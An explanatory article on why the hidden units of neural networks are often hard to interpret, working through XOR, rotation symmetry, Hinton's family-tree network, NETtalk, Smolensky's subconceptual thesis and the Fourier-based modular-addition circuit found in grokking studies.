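# Microfeatures in hidden layers and why people often cannot understand them

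## Hidden layers, microfeatures and what it means to understand one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Such networks sort photographs, read X-rays, predict the shapes of proteins and write text. A large network computes a great many intermediate quantities between its input and its output, and the tuning determines what they are, not a designer. Some match things people have words for, such as an edge in a picture, but many do not. Researchers have been trying since the 1980s to find out what the others track, with uneven success. Much of the difficulty of interpreting them also appears in networks small enough to work through on paper.

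### How a layer computes, and how training changes it

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, or unit. *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (Hinton, 1992) describes it as working in two stages. The neuron first multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results, usually along with a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed function to get a single outgoing number, its activation. The function is normally nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A layer is a row of neurons that receive the same inputs, and "activation" also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

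Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that these layers are called hidden because the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what the other layers should do. Hinton's example is a network that reads handwritten digits, with 256 inputs (one for each small patch of the image), nine hidden units, and ten outputs (one for each digit). Somebody has to label each training image with the right digit, but nobody supplies the right values for the hidden units.

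Training starts from small random weights, because hidden units that all started with equal weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical. For each example, the computer compares the outputs y with the desired outputs d. The total error is E = ½ Σ(y − d)², summed over outputs and examples. Gradient descent lowers E in small steps. It computes the slope ∂E/∂w for each weight w, which is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases, and moves the weight in the opposite direction: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size.

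One could find the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but that takes one run per weight. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass. Paul Werbos invented it around 1974, and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it popular. At an output unit, the slope of E with respect to the activation is y − d. Multiplying that by the slope of the nonlinearity gives the unit's error signal, and multiplying the error signal by the activation arriving along a connection gives the slope for that connection's weight. For a hidden unit, which has no d, the slope of E with respect to the activation is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight on the connection between them. The rest of the calculation is the same, and it repeats layer by layer back to the input.

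Rumelhart and colleagues point out that choosing when a hidden unit should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". That choice is based only on the network's total error, E, which doesn't depend on whether a person could name what the unit represents.

### Exclusive or, by hand

The smallest problem that needs a hidden layer is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron cannot compute XOR. Suppose the neuron switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. It has to stay off for (0, 0), so b is zero or negative. It has to switch on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum. The neuron therefore also switches on for (1, 1), where it should be off. A linear model that minimizes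 the squared error does no better and outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR. The textbook's solution, written out, is h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both hidden units are easy to understand here. The first counts the inputs that are on, and the second comes on only when both are. Together they send the two input pairs that need the answer 1 to the same point, and one weighted sum can then compute the answer. The hidden units must be nonlinear because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so two linear layers would be equivalent to one.

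The same network can show a step of training. Say the weight from h₂ to the output is −1 when it ought to be −2. For the input (1, 1) the output is then 2 − 1 = 1 where the target is 0, so the error signal is 1. The slope for each output weight is that signal times the activation behind it: 2 for the weight from h₁, 1 for the weight from h₂. With a step size of 0.1 the weights move from 1 to 0.8 and from −1 to −1.1, and the output for (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.5. The backward pass also gives h₁ an error signal of 1 and h₂ an error signal of −1, so the weights into h₁ should fall and those into h₂ should rise. (The step slightly spoils the answers for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is one reason why training takes many sweeps.)

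The textbook uses whole numbers picked by hand and warns that gradient descent would usually not find such clean values. Gradient descent can also find a solution that people did not expect. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams first drew their own network for XOR, with direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit that came on when both inputs were on. They then trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck only twice. One trained network, after 558 sweeps through the four cases, had a hidden unit that came on when both inputs were off. The two networks give the same answers, but someone who had studied only the first would misread the second.

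### Width and depth

A wider layer has more neurons side by side, so it can extract more features from the same input at the same stage. For example, Rumelhart and colleagues gave a network with four inputs and four hidden units the parity problem, an extension of XOR to longer inputs in which the output should be 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. After 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns, the number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of inputs that were off, and output weights of alternating sign turned this count into odd or even. The three researchers had not thought of solving parity by counting before they ran the procedure. Extra width also sped up learning. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, found that XOR took about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32.

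A second hidden layer takes the first layer's features as input instead of the raw data, so it builds features out of features. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses a tent-shaped function to show how much this can matter. Between 0 and 1, the function is T(x) = 2x up to ½ and 2(1 − x) after that, so it rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Three ReLU neurons in two layers can compute it as ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)).

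Feeding the output of one tent into another gives a function with two peaks and four straight pieces. The first tent's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval, so the second tent produces a complete tent there. The output then falls back to 0 over the second half, which produces the mirror image. Each further tent doubles the number of pieces, so k tents in a row give 2ᵏ pieces. Adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give p × q.

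Telgarsky turns this into a classification task, with 2ᵏ points along a line, labeled alternately 0 and 1. For k = 43, a network with 86 layers of two neurons each classifies every point correctly, while a two-layer network misclassifies at least a sixth of them even with 524,288 neurons per layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) finds a similar advantage for deep networks in general, and attributes it to layers that map several separate regions of the input space onto the same output. Later layers can then reuse one computation for all of those regions.

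These results are about what a network of a given size can represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) places the tent argument in approximation theory, which does not consider training, and gradient descent might never find the tents. Still, the results show that a feature can be simple to compute but very hard to describe in terms of the input. After ten tents, one neuron's output is above ½ on 512 separate intervals of the line. Someone who watched only that neuron and the raw input would see it switch on and off with no obvious pattern, even though it is computed by applying one short rule ten times.

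### What a neuron stands for

A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks internally, in one neuron or in a combination of several. The tidiest arrangement would be one neuron per concept, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation each concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. What a single neuron contributes is then a microfeature, a property finer than the concepts people consciously use, many of which together make up one such concept. (Paul Smolensky soon built a general thesis about the mind on this idea.)

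Working this way helps a network generalize. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the connections of every neuron in the chimpanzee pattern, including those shared with the gorilla pattern, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, without a separate rule for reasoning by analogy. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections shift the fact from the part of the pattern that all apes share to the part specific to chimpanzees.

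The price is that the single neuron may mean nothing much. A toy problem in the backpropagation chapter of Rumelhart and colleagues makes the point about as baldly as one could ask. The network has to pass eight different items through three hidden units and recover them on the other side. Three on-off units have exactly eight settings, so a binary code would do, and often that is what training finds. In the run they print, some units settle at half strength:

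| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unit 2 is on for items 2 to 5 and off for the rest. Those four items have nothing else in common, because the items have no properties beyond being different from one another. The grouping is an accident of the initial weights, but the network needs it. Here three units represent eight items, and the superposition hypothesis extends this idea to large networks, proposing that they store more features than they have neurons.

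Building a network by hand doesn't guarantee understanding it either. Hinton and colleagues observe that people who set every connection themselves find it easier to believe they understand the result, but that this understanding is often illusory if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Why training does not favor readable neurons

In a linear hidden layer, nothing in training favors readable neurons, even when they would work just as well as unreadable ones. An example with two neurons is enough to show why.

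Let a network predict hourly pay from years of schooling, x₁, and years of work, x₂. Its first hidden neuron copies schooling, its second copies work, and the output is y = 2h₁ + h₂. Someone with ten years of schooling and five of work gets 2·10 + 5 = 25. Now rotate the hidden layer with the matrix Q, whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The new neurons are

g₁ = 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ and g₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂.

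Changing the output weights from (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2) undoes the rotation. For the same person, g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 11, so the output is 0.4·2 + 2.2·11 = 25. The two networks agree for every other person too, because 0.4g₁ + 2.2g₂ multiplies out to 2x₁ + x₂. But we have no word for g₁, which is six tenths of a person's schooling minus eight tenths of their working life.

If the hidden layer computes h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂h, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ for any invertible matrix Q without changing the outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full range of this freedom for linear networks with one hidden layer. It allowed them to choose weights for which the hidden activations of a set of items, plotted as points, trace out an elephant, while the network still performed its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

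Training often includes a preference for small weights, which rules out some solutions but still leaves more than one. In the pay example, the squared weights add up to 7 both before and after the rotation. Braun and colleagues prove that even the solutions with the smallest possible weights are determined only up to rotations and reflections. In all of these solutions, the same inputs produce similar hidden activations. A researcher can therefore learn something about the task from the layer as a whole, even if every single neuron in it is unreadable.

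The rotated network still represents schooling, but as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's neurons treated as a single quantity. Here the combination is 0.6g₁ + 0.8g₂, which equals x₁ for anybody and 10 for the person above. Someone who already knows to look for schooling can find this direction easily, but it is hard to find a useful direction that nobody has thought of.

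The argument assumes a linear hidden layer, and most hidden layers are not linear. The original network predicts pay of 20 for someone with five years of schooling and ten of work. If each neuron has a ReLU, the rotation changes that prediction to 22, because g₁ comes to −5 and the ReLU sets it to zero. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) makes the general point that applying an activation function to each neuron separately breaks the symmetry, so activations may line up with individual neurons.

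*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogs the known ways to change the weights of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer without changing its function. Apart from reordering the neurons, all of them consist of rescaling features, duplicating them, adding ones that do not alter the output, or undoing any of these, and none is a general rotation. One can rescale a ReLU neuron by tripling the weights into it and dividing the weights out of it by three, and one can add two identical neurons whose effects on the output cancel.

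That is real but limited support for looking at neurons one at a time. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starts, they got six different solutions, in two families whose patterns of similarity were almost unrelated. In wider networks, the patterns could be almost unrelated even when the networks computed exactly the same function. The added neurons that cancel also show that a neuron can respond strikingly to some input and have no effect on the answer. Researchers therefore use ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes in its output. Even a neuron identified by the arithmetic need not match anything people have a word for.

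### Predicting, explaining, and two kinds of opacity

A formula can predict very well without explaining anything. The Rydberg formula, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), gives the wavelengths of spectral lines from pairs of whole numbers. It doesn't explain why the lines are there, which Bohr's model of the atom later did. The philosopher Florian Boge likens trained networks to the formula in this respect. A network's weights don't need to mean anything for it to predict, and whatever its output means comes from how people have described the inputs and outputs.

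The AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a network sorts cases into two classes. It is the chance that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. We can test an explanation of the network in the same way, by using it to make the predictions instead and comparing its AUC with the network's.

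A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works or what it has learned. Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity. The first, *how*, concerns the process by which the network adjusts itself and arrives at its outputs. The second, *what*, concerns the properties of the data that the network has picked up and that drive its success. He argues that the two are independent because researchers can make progress on either while ignoring the other.

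His example of the *how* is a study by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who tracked the hidden layers of some networks during training. The layers first gained information about the desired output and then lost information about the input. (Later work found that this depends heavily on the choice of nonlinearity.) The data were dots on a sphere, and what the dots stood for made no difference.

For the *what*, he turns to particle physics. Chang and colleagues wanted to know which physical quantities their networks relied on to pick out the traces of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. They could test this without examining the networks' connection weights. They reweighted the data so that one chosen quantity had a flat distribution and carried no information, then checked how far performance fell. In one version of the problem, removing the particle's mass destroyed the network's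 ability. In another, the network kept some of its ability until they also removed a quantity that reflects the angles of the outgoing particles.

That study was possible because physicists already had names for mass and angle and could remove them one by one. The method helps much less when the network relies on something nobody has named. Boge goes further and doubts that a network contains a model of its data at all. In his view, a model is a tool that someone uses, and calling one "internal" is a metaphor. He grants, though, that particular neurons in image networks correspond to particular things in the picture, such as edges. A feature, in the sense used here, requires only that something in the network varies with some property of the input. The open question is whether people can work out which property.

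There are at least five ways for a feature to defeat them, and so five questions to put to each case:

1. Is the feature too faint for people to perceive, even though it is there in the input?
2. Does it share its neurons with other features, so that no one neuron shows it on its own?
3. Does it take a mathematical form that people do not recognize, even if the quantity is simple once somebody has translated it?
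4. Does it belong to a set so large that nobody could go through it all, however readable each member might be?
5. Does it lack any counterpart among human concepts, so that there is nothing to translate it into?

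## Two networks of the 1980s whose hidden units were examined

In the 1980s, a researcher could print every weight of a working network on a page or two. Two networks from those years became standard examples of what researchers can and cannot find by reading them. One answered questions about relatives, and the other pronounced English.

### The family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes two invented families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, while Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret, and Jennifer marries Charles. Each person has an Italian counterpart (Colin's is Alfonso).

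The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...", for which the right answer is both Margaret and Jennifer. The statements used twelve relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The two families yield 104 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four.

The input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relations. The person units fed six hidden units, and the relation units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve units, which fed a layer of six, which fed 24 output units, one for each person. Everything the network could use about Colin therefore had to pass through six numbers. To make the problem hard, Hinton chose an input scheme in which only one person unit was on at a time. Colin's input differed from his sister's exactly as much as from an Italian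 grandfather's, so it did not indicate what those six numbers should be.

After 1,500 sweeps through the examples, the network gave every correct answer an activation above 0.8 and every wrong one an activation below 0.2. Hinton then looked at the weights from the 24 people to the six hidden units. These weights are unusually easy to read because only one person unit is on at a time. The weight from that person, together with the bias, determines how active a hidden unit will be, so a drawing of the unit's 24 weights shows which people it responds to.

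Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these properties. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

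No unit for people encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. His explanation is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, and one of the six units for relations only predicted that sex. He expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the first person's sex.

Hinton gives no label to units 3, 4 and 5. The three labels he does give, nationality, generation and branch, are enough to answer 100 of the 104 questions, if we count Margaret and Charles in the branch they married into. With only these labels, Christopher and Penelope become indistinguishable, but this causes no errors because they have the same son and daughter, and only one of them has a wife and only one a husband. Margaret and Victoria also become indistinguishable, as do Charles and James, but the two women have different husbands and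 the two men have different wives. Including their Italian counterparts, this makes eight questions ambiguous, and a fixed guess can get four of them right.

That is a good score for an explanation, but the network did better. In one of two training runs it got all 104 right, so something in it distinguished Margaret from Victoria. Either the labeled units took finer values than their labels suggest, or the unlabeled units distinguished the two women. Redrawing the branches would not help, because the middle generation has three wives with different husbands, and at least two of them would have to share a branch.

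To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Shrinking weights in this way amounts to penalizing the sum of their squares, so two weights of 0.5 add less to the penalty (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5) than a single weight of 1, which adds 1. As a result, training sometimes split one job between two units with similar weights. An unlabeled unit may therefore be doing half of a familiar job rather than tracking something nobody has thought of.

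One can always describe such a unit without a label by listing the people who switch it on. Hinton recommends this to avoid the question of whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each unit divides the 24 people into two sets, and a good representation is a collection of divisions that makes the regularities easy to state. On this view, a label is a short way of giving the list. Units 3, 4 and 5 also have lists, but nobody has found a phrase that summarizes them.

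The four held-out facts tested whether the features were useful beyond the training examples. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four questions are very few, but they were hard. In training, the person in each question had never appeared with the right answer and had appeared with other answers, so a method based on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers. The network also showed a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if most of its features applied to both families.

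### Microfeatures and microinferences

The network belonged to a research program called connectionism, which modeled thought with networks of simple units. The program's best-known group, centered on David Rumelhart and James McClelland, called the approach parallel distributed processing, or PDP. In the group's 1986 volumes, Hinton and colleagues described the connections between microfeatures as "microinferences". A microinference is a rule that if one property is present, another probably is too.

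In Hinton's example from the family trees, a unit might turn on when the first person is old and the relation, such as "husband", normally holds between people of the same age. The unit can then favor old people as the answer. It helps with many facts and also with new cases. If the network learns that a new person, Jane, is old, it will tend to predict that her husband is old too, even though it has no information about him.

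In this scheme, any subset of an item's microfeatures can define a type. All apes might share one subset, and all pets might share another that overlaps with it. Hinton and colleagues add that each connection helps store many items, so nobody can point to where a particular memory is kept.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, took on a messier problem. English spelling has rules but also many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Their network, NETtalk, read text through a window of seven letters and produced the sound of the middle one. Each position in the window had 29 input units, for the 26 letters plus punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in total. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs described how the mouth makes a sound,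 such as whether it is nasal, and five encoded stress and syllable boundaries. The network had 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for each unit.

In one experiment the network learned from 1,024 words of a first-grader's recorded conversation. It first learned to tell vowels from consonants, but it babbled because it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. It learned word boundaries next. Its speech was understandable after ten passes through the training words, and after fifty it got 95% of the sounds right. Without further training, it got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child.

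In another experiment, on the 1,000 most common English words, a network with no hidden layer stopped improving at 82% of the sounds correct, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network then got 77% of the sounds right in a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90% after five training passes through it.

NETtalk could not have done this by memorizing the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random noise to the weights and found that about four bits of precision per weight were enough. That comes to some 80,000 bits for the whole standard network, while the dictionary took up nearly two million bits. The network therefore had to exploit regularities in English spelling, and the hidden layer was the obvious place to look for them.

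About a fifth of the 80 hidden units were strongly active for any given letter in its context. A few had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels. Most took part in several regularities at once, and no single unit was essential. Features shared neurons, which is the second obstacle listed earlier, so people could not understand the network by examining its units one at a time.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared whole patterns. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with the sound /k/, they averaged the activation of every hidden unit. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, or 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program then joined the closest points into groups and kept joining groups until it had a single tree.

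A made-up example with five units shows how clustering can find a distinction that no single unit reliably marks. Each of five vowels switches on every unit except one, a different one for each vowel, and each of five consonants switches on only one unit, also a different one each time. Every unit is then on for four vowels and one consonant, so none of them is a reliable vowel detector. But any two vowels differ in just two units, as do any two consonants, while a vowel and a consonant always differ in at least three, so clustering separates the two classes perfectly.

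In NETtalk, the tree split completely into vowels and consonants. The vowels then divided mainly by letter, while the consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on how similar they sounded. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starts, the weights were completely different and they could not match units with the same function. Yet the three trees were the same apart from some details. They concluded that one should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units, not in single ones.

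The three trees agree, which is good evidence that the grouping is not an accident of one run. It is less clear how much of the grouping came from the network's own learning. Its target output codes already described nearly all vowels by their height (high, medium or low) and nearly all consonants in other terms, so training pushed the two classes apart. Hinton's network was given no such information about nationality or generation. The researchers also chose how to average, and if some units tracked a property that cut across the 79 pairings, such as a letter's position in the word, the averages would have blurred it. Cluster analysis can show how a network arranges categories that people supply, but it is much less suited to finding new ones.

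### Smolensky's coffee

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) developed observations like these into a thesis about the mind. He distinguishes two levels for describing intuitive performance, such as speaking one's native language, in which people do not consciously follow rules. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, while the subconceptual level describes individual units and their activations. In a network that models how people turn "go" into "went", a unit might stand for "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and "go" itself is a large pattern over such features.

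Smolensky hypothesizes that a complete, formal and precise account of intuition is generally possible only at the subconceptual level. A description in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximate.

His best-known illustration came from an opponent. In a 1984 debate Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested how to find a network's representation of coffee: take its representation of a cup with coffee and subtract that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky carried this out with some imagined features. (He notes that the real ones should be finer still.)

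| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. The curved sides come from the cup's shape, and the contact with porcelain belongs to neither coffee nor cup alone. Starting with a can of coffee would leave no porcelain, and starting with a tree with coffee on it would leave no hot liquid. The various coffee patterns share a family resemblance, so the network treats them in similar ways, but no single pattern represents coffee and nothing else. In a traditional symbolic program, by contrast, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, and the other symbols around it provide the context.

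A conceptual description of a network can still be very good. Smolensky describes a hand-built network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires, as though somebody had written the law into it. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of its constraints as possible, violating the law if necessary. The weights determine the network's behavior in general, and the law describes that behavior under ideal conditions. Smolensky compares this to the relation between quantum and Newtonian mechanics.

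Researchers asked people to describe rooms using forty features, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet, and set a network's connections from the statistics of the answers. When the input specifies a ceiling and an oven, the network adds a coffee pot but not a computer. It behaves as if it had a concept of a kitchen, although no single unit represents one.

Smolensky's thesis cannot be true of every network, because the two-unit solution to exclusive or has an exact description in plain words. He limits his claim to intuitive processes and says he is formulating the connectionist position, not proving it. The family-tree network fits the thesis fairly well. Nationality, generation and branch cover most of what the network does, and the remaining questions depend on something those three concepts miss. A better set of concepts might account for those too, though, and the thesis provides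 no way to tell when to stop looking for one.

### Is a working network a theory?

If the exact account of a network is a long list of weights, what do psychologists gain by building one? In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories.

Green makes a similar complaint in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* In an ordinary theory, each hypothetical entity explains something specific. Mendel could not observe genes, but each one accounted for a particular trait. A symbolic model of grammar may contain a rule called ATTACH-NOUN because without it nouns would not be attached to noun phrases. But if someone asks why a network contains unit 123, Green thinks the answer is probably "No reason in particular", since the network would do about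 as well without it. A successful network with 326 units also does not support the idea that the mind uses 326 of anything, because 300 or 350 might have worked equally well.

Green imagines a historian who trains a network to predict the outcomes of political uprisings. Its inputs describe the economy, public morale and the political ideas of the time, and 72 hidden units connect them to the outputs. The predictions are excellent, but the historian can only say that the hidden units form a distributed representation of the situation. According to Green, this historian has learned very little about revolutions, and a simulation adds to our knowledge only if someone can interpret what goes on inside it. He also suspects that networks succeed partly because so many uninterpreted units let them fit almost anything.

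NETtalk supports part of this. None of its units was indispensable, and the units of one trained network did not correspond to those of another. But Green's condition is that somebody can interpret the network's internal activity, not necessarily one unit at a time. The division into vowels and consonants appeared in all three networks Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared, even though their individual units did not match. Hinton's network comes closer to meeting this condition, because three of its person units have functions we can state. If we removed the nationality unit, we would expect the network to confuse English people with their Italian counterparts.

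The connectionists' main reply was that Green and McCloskey were looking for the wrong kind of theory. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, grants that people can use a network merely to implement an existing theory, but argues that connectionism can also supply a few general principles that apply in many domains. Seidenberg borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which systematically describe the findings in one area, and explanatory ones. Goldsmith (1998) uses this distinction to answer Green directly, arguing that Green wants a descriptive theory, with an entity for each phenomenon. A connectionist would explain a phenomenon by showing that it follows from general facts about how such networks learn and represent things. This explanation doesn't require any single unit to stand for something.

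Smolensky makes a related point about physics. The laws of heat are about temperature and pressure, and physicists explain them through the motions of molecules, which individually have neither. Green rejected a similar comparison with early atomic theory, arguing that atoms are ordinary material things and that anyone who could look closely enough at an object would eventually see them. Nobody knows where to look for the units of a network, unless they are supposed to be neurons in the brain. Connectionists were mostly reluctant to say that they were, partly because a typical unit excites some of its neighbors and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

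The reply works better for some questions than others. General principles of learning can explain why networks trained on the same words would group sounds in the same way. In Boge's terms, this is progress on the *how*. It does not tell the historian the *what*, which here means the features of an uprising that the 72 units track. To find those, someone still has to examine the trained network. Some connectionists thought this kind of work was necessary. Hinton wrote that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws" that took heavy computation to apply. Smolensky held that even if a speaker's knowledge of a language is a mass of connection strengths, the science of language should, as far as possible, consist of laws stated in words. He wanted connectionists to work out when and why such laws are good approximations to a network.

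## A network that learned clock arithmetic

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a short law of the kind Smolensky hoped for in a small network that does modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

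The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own input unit, much as Hinton's network received people, so nothing in the input showed that 37 comes after 36. It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It first looked up each symbol's embedding, a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then combined the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, using weights that depended on the inputs. The result went to a hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and the output layer scored each of the 113 possible answers.

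Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 sweeps through these pairs, it had memorized them but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 sweeps. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

### From noise to waves

The embeddings look like noise when read one number at a time. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Across the symbols 0 to 112, a wave can complete from 1 to 56 cycles (faster waves duplicate slower ones). A random table would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts, but the embedding table contained substantial amounts of only six. The later layers relied on five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles.

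A wave with k cycles arranges the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does this in three steps:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each frequency.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine them through two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
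3. The output layer scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to work through. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 on this clock. With one cycle, each hour is about 51.4° of the circle, so 5 sits at 257° and 4 at 206°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 103°, where 2 sits. The scores are:

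| Answer c | One cycle | Two cycles | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2 here, though the second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 hours, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015, because the nearest wrong answer is 1/113 of a turn away and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. This is true of every frequency, because each one puts the same 113 points on the circle in a different order.

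The different orders also make combining frequencies work. At 14 cycles, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at 35 cycles it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one (off by 16) scores about 2.6. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. With a single wave, it would have to multiply the scores by about 1,500 to make the right answer ten times as likely as the next most likely answer. That takes large weights, which training penalized. With all five waves, the network can reach the same ratio without multiplying the scores.

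### How well the formula fits

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores for every combination of a, b and c. The sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. When they used this formula in place of the network, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula thus predicts better than the network, so the remaining 5% of the variance seems to have been mostly noise.

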